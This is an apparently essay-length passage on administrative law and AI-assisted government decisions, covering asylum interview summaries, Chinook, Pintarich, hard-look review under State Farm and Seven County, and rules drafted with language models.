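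*Mehrara* (2024) followed the same pattern. The officer doubted the logic of a study plan even though the applicants had explained how it built on earlier education, work and business plans. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why that doubt outweighed the evidence. He did not find that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion or made the process unfair, or that its use was sufficiently connected to the error.

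An applicant who challenges the tool itself must therefore show that it caused a specific legal error, for instance by hiding a document from the officer. Karas (2026) points out in *AI and accountability* that applicants bear the burden of proof but often cannot get the information they would need. Justice Battista thought he could decide *Mehrara* without the material Chinook had generated, but he cautioned that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice.

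The Canadian approach works fairly well for omissions, because whatever a summary leaves out tends to be missing from the reasons too. If a program leaves out an applicant's study plan, the officer's refusal will probably not mention it either, and the judge can see the gap without knowing how it arose. The approach works less well when the program distorts a claim, since the officer may then give sensible reasons for rejecting the distorted version. The approach also depends on the applicant going to court.

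### The Home Office's interview summaries

Chinook rearranges information, whereas two tools at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, write new text. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in applicants' countries, using the department's country notes. All caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026.

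The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilots. In two phases in 2024, 60 and then 45 decision-makers used the summaries, while a comparison group of 15 worked without them. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes (32%) less with the tool, which implies a review time of about 49 minutes instead of 72. Of the 26 people who answered the first survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The summary did not show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers had wanted to keep the pilot simple.

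Reviewers checked a sample of the resulting decisions and found similar quality in both groups. But technical specialists had read every summary before any decision-maker saw it, and had removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Because decision-makers saw only checked summaries, the pilot could not show whether they would notice a bad one. Even with the faulty summaries removed, 23% of users were not fully confident in the information.

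The 50 decision-makers who used the search tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case compared with a comparison group of 30. The evaluation found that 5% said they were not confident in the tool's answers, but it did not report how many answers were wrong.

In March 2026 the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. The opinion accepts that a caseworker who uses the summary as an aid and still considers all the source material does nothing wrong. The danger arises if the caseworker relies instead on a summary that has left something out. On the same reasoning as Lord Justice Sedley's, the barristers wrote that the human decision-maker must consider the omitted point, and that it is no answer that the software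 did.

They also thought that the Home Office had to make proper inquiries into how accurate the tools were, and that fairness entitled applicants to know about the summary and see it. The applicant is best placed to notice if the summary misreports the interview. The stockyard agencies won their second case because they had not been given a similar chance to respond. The opinion is weaker on the search tool. They assumed that the tool, like the summaries, lacked source references, but users in the pilot had reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries.

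In reply to a freedom of information request in 2025, the Home Office said that the summary does not remove the need for the decision-maker to review the full transcript. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister then responsible, repeated that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, and said that regular quality checks assess whether they have considered every document submitted in support of a claim. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) objects that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript. The Home Office and the objection can both be right, because a caseworker may read a 50-page transcript after the summary without comparing the two, and may then remember the summary better.

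The answer is legally sound if caseworkers follow the rule, but the barristers doubted that they could do so and still save time. Sam Illingworth, who writes about AI, argues more bluntly in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That slightly overstates the point, because someone who already knows the outline of a story reads it faster. The pilot's users also described the summary as a refresher, which suggests that it sometimes replaced a second reading rather than the first. But the Home Office has not published anything that would show whether caseworkers were reading faster or skipping pages.

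### What happened after the launch

A week before the launch, Norris answered an MP's question about error rates with the figures from the 2024 pilot. Specialists then sampled 203 summaries from live use between April and July 2026. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed the first assessment, and 30 of the 56 that went to a second assessment failed again. Those 30 are 15% of the whole sample.

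These rates are worse than the pilot's 9%, but the two exercises measured different things. Specialists in the pilot rejected summaries with missing information. Under the marking rules for the later sample, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting one's bearings in the case or scores badly for consistency. Reviewers also score whether it omits the most important facts, but a bad score for that cannot make it fail. Yet under the law on mandatory factors, an omission matters more than an inconsistency, and it is also harder to notice.

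The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of the summaries, though that figure is uncertain because it relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases. The low percentage is less of a problem for estimating the error rate than it sounds. If the 203 summaries checked were a random sample, the true rate of first-stage failures was probably between about 16% and 28%. The low percentage is a more serious problem if the Home Office relies on such checks to catch individual errors, because almost every faulty summary will reach a caseworker unchecked.

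The group found that applicants still do not learn that software summarised their interviews. It says both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. In October 2026 the borders inspectorate asked the group for more information while deciding what to inspect the following year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy, and that it would publish updated evaluations.

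Asylum decisions also contained errors before the software arrived. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports that the National Audit Office found "significant or fail errors" in 42% of the asylum decisions it sampled from the year to May 2025. A tired caseworker reading a long transcript also misses things. Nobody has published the comparison that matters, between decisions made with unchecked summaries and decisions made without summaries.

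### How many faults get through

An example shows why the missing measurement matters. Suppose the department decides 10,000 cases with the help of summaries, and 9% of the summaries (900) are faulty. If caseworkers read the transcripts closely enough to catch 95% of the faulty summaries, they miss 45, but if they catch half, they miss 450. The table also applies the two rates from the live sample.

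| Faulty summaries that caseworkers catch | Uncaught if 9% are faulty | Uncaught if 15% are faulty | Uncaught if 22% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 75 | 110 |
| 80% | 180 | 300 | 440 |
| 50% | 450 | 750 | 1,100 |
| 20% | 720 | 1,200 | 1,760 |

Halving the rate of faulty summaries halves the number that get through, but so does raising the share that are caught from 50% to 75%. The Home Office has published estimates of how often summaries are faulty, but not of how often faulty ones are caught. People tend to accept a machine's output with too little checking, so the catch rate may not be high.

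An uncaught fault doesn't always make a decision unlawful. The error may be minor, such as the wrong date for a bus journey, or the caseworker may grant asylum anyway. But relatively few serious faults would be enough to cancel the savings from using summaries. Saving 23 minutes on each of 10,000 cases frees about 3,800 hours, worth about £115,000 at an assumed £30 per hour of a caseworker's time. The Open Rights Group's opinion cites a report in The Times that each asylum appeal costs about £4,000. At that cost, 29 extra appeals would use up the saving. With a 50% catch rate, the 9% column leaves 450 cases with uncaught faults that could lead to those appeals.

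### Output that nobody decided

At the Home Office a person intends to grant or refuse the claim, but in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) the Federal Court of Australia had to decide the effect of a computer-generated letter stating a decision that no official had meant to make. A tax official dealing with a man who owed income tax and interest on it entered information into a program, which generated a letter from a template. The letter went out without the official checking the text. It gave the man a payout figure of about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by the end of January 2015. He paid, but the tax office then said that it had never forgiven the rest of the interest and that he still owed it.

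Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter expressed a conclusion, but no official had reached one, so the tax office had made no decision to forgive the interest and the letter did not bind it.

Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", because technology had changed how agencies decide and some decisions now involve no human thought. He also thought an agency should not be able to issue something that looked like a decision to everyone who received it, and later disown it by pointing to what had been in an official's mind.

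The majority's rule fits the older cases on consideration, since a person who has not thought about a question has not decided it. It also lets an applicant argue that an application is still undecided if a program sent out a refusal that no official considered. But it lets an agency use its own carelessness as a defence against someone who relied on its letter. Mr Pintarich had no way of knowing whether a human had read the letter he received. Justice Kerr's approach places that risk on the organisation that chose the template, which seems fairer, although it would sometimes bind the state to a concession that nobody with authority meant to make.

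New Zealand's Court of Appeal leaned towards holding the agency responsible in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), summarised in the law firm Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review*. The Ministry of Justice's software confused conviction dates with sentencing dates and so misreported how many convictions a man had. He said this had harmed him in later court proceedings and in applications for jobs and tenders. The High Court had thought producing the report was "essentially mechanical" and therefore not an exercise of public power that judges could review. The appeal judges disagreed, because the ministry ran the system under its own authority, and police and judges used the underlying data every day. They held the ministry responsible for the data's accuracy.

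This is consistent with *Pintarich*, because an agency may be held responsible for a wrong statement its computer produces even if the statement is not a decision, just as it would be for a clerk's typing error. The New Zealand judges did not finally settle how far such review goes, because the ministry had already corrected the man's report, partly by removing the column of conviction dates.

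## Hard-look review of agency reasoning in the United States

Someone who challenges a decision about a visa or a mine often has to reconstruct the official's reasoning from a few documents. American agencies produce a fuller record when they make general rules, such as pollution limits or car safety standards. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must usually publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and explain the final rule in writing, so judges can examine its reasoning directly.

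The Act tells courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges once upheld a rule if they could think of a sensible ground for it. They became stricter around 1970, when Congress was giving agencies large new powers over safety and the environment. In *Greater Boston Television Corp. v. FCC* (1970), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, said it would intervene if an agency had not taken a "hard look" at the main problems. A year later, in *Overton Park*, the Supreme Court added that judges should check whether the official had considered the relevant factors, without substituting their own judgment for the official's. "Hard look" first described what the agency had to do, but lawyers now also use the term for the court's review.

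### *State Farm* and the missing airbags

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required seatbelts in new cars since the late 1960s, but too few people wore them, so it turned to "passive restraints", which work without any action by the passenger. These were either airbags or door-mounted belts that closed around the passenger automatically. In 1977 the agency estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. The Transportation Secretary ordered manufacturers to install one or the other, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year.

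In 1981 a new Secretary reopened the question because the car industry was struggling, and the agency repealed the requirement before it took effect. The agency still thought the technology worked. But in 1977 it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, whereas manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and once detached would work like ordinary seatbelts. The agency said it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points, and that a cost of about $1 billion was therefore no longer reasonable. State Farm, an insurer, and an association of insurers sued.

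Justice White wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". He listed four failures that would normally make a rule arbitrary. Suppose that a council, acting under the invented Street Stalls Act, bans all stalls within 20 metres of a junction. It could fail in each of the four ways:

- It relies on a factor that the legislature did not intend it to consider, for example by adopting the ban to protect shops from competition.
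- It entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem, such as whether a barrier would make the stalls safe.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence, as when it says that stalls near junctions cause accidents but its own survey found none.
- Its explanation is too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise. The council might claim that the ban will end traffic accidents throughout the town.

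The first failure is the same as relying on a forbidden factor. The second, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, goes further than the British and Australian rules on mandatory factors, because the statute need not mention that aspect, even by implication. The vehicle safety Act did not mention airbags, so a British court would probably have treated them as a permissible factor and asked whether ignoring them was irrational. The American judges looked instead at what the agency itself had said about the problem.

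The agency's worst mistake was of the second kind. If detachable belts did not protect people, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which the agency still considered effective. Yet "not one sentence" of its statement discussed this option. The carmakers' lawyers told the court that airbags might be hard to fit in small cars and that the public might dislike them, but the judges refused to consider reasons that the agency had not given. Justice White did not require agencies to discuss every conceivable alternative, but this agency had to discuss airbags because its existing standard already relied on them. All nine justices agreed that it was wrong to ignore the airbag option.

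The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. Surveys of drivers with automatic belts showed that belt use more than doubled. The agency discounted the surveys because the owners were unusual buyers and because their cars would not start unless the belts were fastened. The court accepted this as a matter for the agency's expertise. But the agency had overlooked a difference between the two types of belt. Once a driver reattaches an automatic belt, it keeps working by itself, whereas an ordinary belt must be fastened on every trip. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, so many of them might start wearing one all of the time.

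Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, thought the agency's explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model". He had a point, since the majority came close to making its own prediction about drivers. But the majority based its argument about inertia on the agency's own studies and left the prediction to the agency.

The court ordered the agency to reconsider, but not to keep the requirement. According to a Justice Department brief, the Secretary then adopted a new standard that phased in passive restraints from September 1986.

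### Answering comments

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider what the public submits, and courts have concluded that agencies must respond to significant comments. An agency must respond to a comment that, if correct, would undermine the reasons for the rule, but it can ignore one that says only "I hate this rule".

In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a major air pollution rule because the agency had failed to answer comments. Ozone pollution drifts across state borders, and the Clean Air Act requires each state to limit emissions that harm its neighbours. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that 23 states had no adequate plan for doing so, and wrote a single plan for all of them. It set the pollution controls at the point where further spending would barely improve the air downwind. Courts then suspended the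 EPA's rejection of 12 states' own plans, so the federal plan could not apply in those states, which accounted for more than 70% of the emissions it was meant to address. Some of the remaining states and several industry groups argued that the EPA had never explained why the same controls still made sense without those 12 states.

An example with invented numbers shows why the number of states could matter. Suppose a strict control costs $10 million in each of two states, and lowers ozone downwind by three units if the nearer state adopts it and by one unit if the farther state does. Together the states pay $20 million for four units, or $5 million a unit. If the nearer state drops out, the farther one pays $10 million for one unit, and the control may no longer be worthwhile.

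The EPA had said only that the plan would continue to apply to whichever states remained. Justice Gorsuch, writing for five justices, wrote that this showed the agency knew about the concern, but that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The court suspended the plan for the challengers while the litigation continued.

Justice Barrett dissented, joined by three others. She thought the number of states probably made no difference to the EPA's limits, because the agency seemed to have set them industry by industry from nationwide costs. She also doubted that anyone had raised the issue. The closest comment was one sentence warning that the EPA might need to do "a new assessment and modeling of contribution" if it treated the states' plans differently. That sentence appeared under a heading that called the EPA's rejection of those plans premature, and the EPA had answered it as a complaint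 about timing. The agency explained in April 2024 why the number of states was irrelevant, but that was too late for the court to consider.

Justice Barrett's reading of the comment is the more natural one. If she was right, the EPA lost for not answering a question that hardly anyone would have found in the comments. In a different case, the Fifth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, held that an EPA equation for calculating fuel economy was "unreasonable and unreasonably explained" because the agency had ignored comments.

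### Deference after *Seven County*

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to be much less demanding about environmental studies. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of certain projects before approving them, but lets them decide how much weight those effects deserve. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A *Harvard Law Review* note, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), reports that the Surface Transportation Board, which approves railways, produced a study of more than 3,600 pages, about 3,000 of which were supporting information and replies to comments. The study mentioned the extra drilling and refining the railway would enable, but did not fully analyse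 their effects. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval for this and other reasons.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*). Courts must defer substantially to an agency's reasonable choices about how broad and detailed a study should be. The agency also need not study the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones. Justice Sotomayor and two others reached the same result on the narrower ground that the law on railways did not allow the Board to refuse approval because of drilling or refining, so studying their effects could not have influenced its decision. Her reasoning fits the rules on mandatory factors well, since it makes little sense to require officials to consider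 something they cannot lawfully act on.

The Harvard note criticises the majority for treating the level of detail as a matter of agency discretion. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court had told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean. NEPA calls for a "detailed" statement, so the majority could have decided how much detail that word requires, but it left the choice to the agency and explained why in only a few sentences. The note raises the concern that courts can now choose how much to defer by classifying a question as one of law or discretion. That classification matters a good deal for a duty to consider. Australian judges read the statute to decide whether a duty to consider the environment extends to each species of beetle, while under *Seven County* an American agency largely decides this for itself.

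Lower courts have followed the decision closely. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers, reviewed 44 rulings that applied it and found that agencies had won more than 80% of them. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which the Ninth Circuit said that an agency need not "compose the Aeneid" to write a sufficiently detailed study. The Eighth Circuit thought that shorter environmental assessments deserved even more deference than full studies.

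The Ninth Circuit applied *Seven County* again in March 2026. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Arizona Mining Reform Coalition v. United States Forest Service* (2026) explains that tribes and environmental groups were trying to stop the transfer of forest land, including a sacred site, to a copper-mining company. The court refused to block the transfer while the case continued. O'Connor and colleagues report that the court held that the Forest Service did not have to evaluate a separate housing development along with the mine.

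Agencies can still lose these cases. According to WilmerHale, a court in Washington State rejected a Forest Service study because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on. A court in Alaska rejected another because the agency had built its growth assumptions into the purpose of the project, which ruled out reasonable alternatives. But when courts find a mistake, they increasingly send the study back and leave the project's approval in force. In some cases they have also inferred where an agency drew the limits of its study, then deferred to that choice. This is hard to reconcile with *State Farm*, where the judges refused to supply reasons the agency had not given.

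*Seven County* mostly concerns the scope and detail of environmental studies, though some courts have begun to apply its deference to decisions about endangered species. The ordinary test still applies to rules like those in *State Farm* and *Ohio*, and it does not always favour challengers. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) records that in June 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld a 2024 rule tightening the limit on fine soot from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. States and industry groups had called the rule arbitrary, and the EPA itself had asked the court to cancel it, saying that the agency had been unreasonable not to consider costs.

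### Does the test slow agencies down?

Critics of hard-look review say that it makes rules slow and expensive to write, an effect that scholars call ossification. Agencies have good reason to answer every sentence in the comments because they can lose a rule over one they missed. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, say that interest groups submit comments mainly to preserve their arguments for court. Agencies respond by nearly finishing a rule before they invite comments, and then use the final text to protect it against lawsuits. If so, a long explanation may reflect only careful legal work rather than consideration of the comments.

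Justice Kavanaugh made a similar complaint about environmental studies in *Seven County*, arguing that delays meant fewer projects started construction. In that case, the lawsuit seems to have caused more of the delay than the study did. The railway's backers applied in May 2020, and the Board gave final approval 19 months later, including the time spent on its long study. The litigation then lasted 41 months.

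Much of the delay in the car-restraint rule came from politics, although its history also looks like good evidence for the critics. The government first proposed passive restraints in 1969 and began phasing them in 17 years later, after more than 60 official notices. Courts upheld versions of the requirement in 1972 and 1979. But drivers hated cars that would not start until they buckled up, so Congress banned regulators from requiring that system. Successive Secretaries also disagreed about whether to require passive restraints at all. In *State Farm*, the court stopped the government from repealing a safety rule too hastily. Hard-look review can slow deregulation as well as regulation, so people's views of it tend to depend on which they want.

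A 2008 study by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, cited in the Harvard note, found that courts upheld about 64% of agency actions under the arbitrariness test in cases about the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. WilmerHale's figure of more than 80% suggests that agencies now do better in environmental cases, but the two studies cover different agencies, periods and kinds of dispute. The Supreme Court was deferential in environmental cases long before 2025. According to *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen NEPA cases that the Court has decided.

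These lawsuit counts cannot show how often agencies abandoned rules, or never proposed them, because they feared losing in court, which would be the most serious form of ossification.

### Rules drafted by language models

Language models could make long explanations take much less work to write. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) quotes from the report. Officials expected the model to do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He also said the department did not need perfect rules, or even very good ones, and wanted "good enough".

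The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump created, had gone further in 2025 by proposing to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds to review each public comment. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would read 3,000 words in 12 minutes, but final rules often run to hundreds of pages. If a comment takes two minutes to read, an average of 0.01 seconds per comment leaves time to read one in 12,000.

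DOGE also had a tool called SweetREX, which a third-year economics student had created and which ran mainly on Gemini. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* says that DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations. SweetREX reportedly also wrote all of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's deregulatory rules. Staff had to explain in writing if they disagreed with SweetREX, but could approve a repeal without writing anything. This reverses the burden in *State Farm*, where the agency had to give reasons for repealing a rule.

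Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, argue that rules produced in this way would be vulnerable in court. Part of their argument concerns the rules themselves. They wrote that models invent facts, agree too readily with users and struggle with long documents. A model that invents a fact or misses part of the evidence can easily produce one of the four failures in *State Farm*. These weaknesses may fade as models improve, but the rest of their argument does not depend on how often models make mistakes.

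Agencies have used mathematical models for decades, for example to predict how pollution spreads. Courts require an agency that relies on a model to explain the model's assumptions and methods, recognise its limits and defend any part that someone challenges. Ascher and Lewis would apply the same rule to language models. An agency would have to explain how it chose the model, what instructions it gave, how it checked the results and why it considers them reliable. Ascher and Lewis also argue that an agency cannot satisfy its duty to consider the evidence by approving whatever the model produces.

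The comparison between language models and other computer models works better for some uses than for others. When an agency predicts ozone levels with a computer model, the prediction is part of the evidence for the rule, so the rule is only as reliable as the model. The same is true when an agency uses a language model to estimate how many people will wear a new kind of seat belt. But if officials have already decided on a rule and use a language model to draft the explanation, they can check each statement against the evidence without knowing how the model works, so a court would have much less reason to ask about the model.

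Jones and Ünel, writing in the same symposium, expect courts to be fairly permissive about agencies' use of AI. The Administrative Procedure Act does not prohibit computational tools, and agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise comments. If the published rule rests on evidence, answers the significant comments and gives coherent reasons, they think a court is unlikely to investigate how the agency used AI. A judge who already distrusts the agency's reasons may still count its reliance on AI against it. They advise agencies to disclose how they used AI and to have a model propose several options with their advantages and disadvantages. DOGE's former general counsel writes that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do "substantial work" after using AI.

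The Center for Progressive Reform thinks a deeper danger is that if a model gave weight to a factor Congress did not want considered, the agency would unknowingly have relied on that factor too. The concern is fair, but such reliance would be difficult to prove in court. Canadian applicants who complained only that officials had used software lost their cases, and American judges may well rule the same way unless the instructions to the model or the reasons in the rule reveal the forbidden factor.

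Jones and Ünel are probably right about what courts will do, and this exposes a weakness in the test. The agency lost on airbags in *State Farm* because its statement did not discuss requiring them. Today an official could ask a language model to list every alternative to a repeal and write a paragraph rejecting each. The paragraph on airbags might mention small cars and public resistance, reasons the court would not accept from the carmakers' lawyers. A court would have to judge the paragraph on its content because it would now appear in the agency's own statement, even if no official had thought about airbags at all. If the paragraph was plausible and consistent with the evidence, it would probably pass.

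### Comments sorted by software

Agencies already use AI to sort public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

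The duty to respond depends on the arguments in the comments, so counting supporters and opponents does little to satisfy it. In *Ohio*, a tool could have correctly labelled the decisive comment as opposed to the plan and filed it under "timing", roughly as the EPA's own staff understood it, and the agency would still have lost. A more useful tool would extract each objection and identify what that objection, if correct, would mean for the rule.

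The D.C. Circuit's warning about "severely skewed" staff summaries also applies to summaries written by software, so an agency needs to know how well its tool summarises comments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) suggests treating language models like junior employees, whose work a manager must review. Ascher would not use a model where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the work, and he is unsure whether summaries of thousands of comments pass that test. He proposes running the tool on comments from past rules and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis. He also proposes checking its summaries of new comments against a sample that staff have independently judged to be significant.

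Either method is better than reading a random sample. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments, ten of which raise points it must answer. If staff check the tool's work on 200 comments chosen at random, there is only about a one in ten chance that the sample includes any of the ten, so the tool could miss them all and still appear to work perfectly. With past rules, staff already know which comments mattered, including any that they overlooked at the time and that later persuaded a court, so they can count how many the tool finds.

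## Duties to give reasons, and reasons drafted by AI

Unlike an American agency that makes a general rule, an official who decides about one person may have no duty to explain the decision. Judges in Britain and Australia have never imposed a general duty to give reasons. In *Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond* (1986), the High Court of Australia refused to do so when a public servant wanted to know why he had been denied a promotion. Someone who wants reasons usually has to find a statute that requires them, or persuade a court that withholding them would be unfair.

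### When officials must explain themselves

Many statutes require reasons. Under a 1977 Australian Act, a person affected by a federal decision can often demand a written statement of the findings, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. The American Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency that denies a written request to state its grounds briefly.

Fairness sometimes requires decision-makers to give reasons even when the statute does not mention them. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Home Secretary had to tell prisoners serving life sentences for murder why he had set a longer minimum term than the judges recommended. Without the reasons, a prisoner could not tell whether he had grounds to challenge the decision.

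The Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar result in *Baker* (1999), where a mother of four Canadian-born children faced deportation to Jamaica. The court held that she was entitled to reasons because so much depended on the decision. The only reasons were a junior officer's notes, which the court found so hostile that it set aside the decision against her for apparent bias. *Selecting a Standard of Review*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, proposes that Canadian courts now recognise a general duty to give reasons.

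The European Union's treaties require its institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. The statement must allow the person concerned to understand the decision and a court to review it, but it need not cover every fact.

### How good the reasons must be

*South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004) sets the usual British standard for adequate reasons. Mrs Porter, a Romany Gypsy, had lived for years without permission in a mobile home on protected land outside London. A planning inspector allowed her to stay because she was ill and had no other site to live on. The council complained that the inspector had not properly explained how her earlier unlawful occupation affected the decision.

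The House of Lords upheld the permission. Lord Brown said that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, so that a reader can tell why the official made the decision and how they resolved the main disputed issues. Reasons can be short and need not mention every relevant factor. They fail if they leave a substantial doubt about whether the official made a legal error, but judges should not be quick to find such an error. The inadequate reasons must also have caused the challenger real prejudice.

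A planning committee in Kent fell short of this standard in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). It approved about 600 homes, most of them in a protected landscape. The council's planning officers had warned of serious harm and recommended a smaller scheme. The minutes recorded that trees and other screening would reduce the harm, but the officers had doubted this and the committee did not explain why it disagreed. Environmental assessment regulations required reasons, so the UK Supreme Court quashed the permission. Lord Carnwath added that fairness alone may require reasons when a committee rejects its officers' advice and departs from important planning policies.

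If the committee had followed the officers' advice, the officers' report would normally have supplied the reasons. A decision-maker who rejects expert advice has no one else's explanation to rely on.

Canada's standard comes from *Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov's parents were Russian spies living in Toronto under false names when he was born. Almost everyone born in Canada is a citizen, with an exception for the children of foreign governments' diplomats and other representatives or employees. The official in charge of citizenship records relied on an analyst's report to apply the exception to Vavilov. Vavilov had argued that the exception covered only the children of people with diplomatic immunity, and the report did not address the main points in his favour. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the decision was unreasonable.

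The court said that officials must "meaningfully grapple with key issues or central arguments". Administrative Law Matters' *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov*, an excerpt from a paper by the legal scholar Paul Daly, shows that this requirement can decide a case. In *Mason*, a tribunal applied a deportation provision to a man who had fired a gun at a concert. He said the provision covered only threats to national security, and that the tribunal's reading would also catch bar fights and schoolyard fights. The tribunal did not respond to the argument about fights, and its decision was overturned. In another case, about whether Canada Post had to inspect its carriers' routes for hazards, the Supreme Court upheld the decision of an appeals officer who had worked through both sides' submissions.

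Long reasons can also be inadequate. Commercial Litigation Blog's *Words, words, words are not enough to constitute reasons* describes a habit among Canadian regulators of setting out the statute, repeating the evidence and announcing a result. In *Cavendish Farms*, the Alberta Court of Appeal held that such reasons are inadequate if they do not connect the evidence to the result.

### Precedents without an explanation

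*Pepa* (2025) applied the same idea to legal authorities. Dorinela Pepa arrived in Canada with a permanent resident visa, but officials questioned whether she could stay and referred her to a hearing. Her visa expired before the hearing ended in a removal order. The statute allows an appeal by anyone who "holds a permanent resident visa", but the Immigration Appeal Division said that she no longer held one.

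Administrative Law Matters' *A Pepa Talk on Reasonableness Review and Remedies* explains what was wrong with the earlier cases the division relied on. One interpreted an older version of the provision, and several others simply followed it. Another concerned a visa that the government had revoked, rather than one that had expired. The division also brushed aside a case on the older provision that favoured Ms Pepa. Justice Martin, writing for six of the nine judges, held that a tribunal needs "more than a few citations" to cases about another provision or very different facts, and must explain why they still apply.

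The majority then interpreted the provision itself and concluded that Ms Pepa could appeal. Justice Rowe agreed that the division's reasons were inadequate but would have sent the case back, since the division knew the statute better. Two other judges thought the old cases were relevant enough and would have upheld the decision. Daly supports the majority on the reasons but calls its second step "stark-naked correctness review", meaning that the judges substituted their own answer. That criticism is persuasive, because a gap in the reasons shows only that the tribunal did not justify its answer, which is a good ground for sending the case back but a weaker one for the court to decide it.

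### Why the timing of reasons matters

Reasons are evidence of deliberation partly because writing them is a form of deliberation. The Quebec Court of Appeal once observed that people who decide cases often don't discover that a first impression was wrong until they try to justify it. An officer under the invented Street Stalls Act who intends to refuse the baker because of a dangerous junction may notice, when required to write down what makes it dangerous, that the accident reports concern a different street.

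This works only if the official writes before deciding, or at least before someone sues. American courts therefore judge an agency on the grounds it gave at the time, a rule that comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought its shares while arranging its reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, because it thought judges' rules on trustees forbade it. The Supreme Court held that those rules did not go that far. The commission's lawyers also defended the order by citing its experience with reorganisations, but the court refused to uphold it on a ground the commission had not relied on. *State Farm* applied the same rule to the carmakers' arguments about airbags.

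The commission then made the same order again, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947, so the managers gained only a four-year delay. But this time the commission itself had decided that its experience justified the order, whereas in 1943 only its lawyers had said so.

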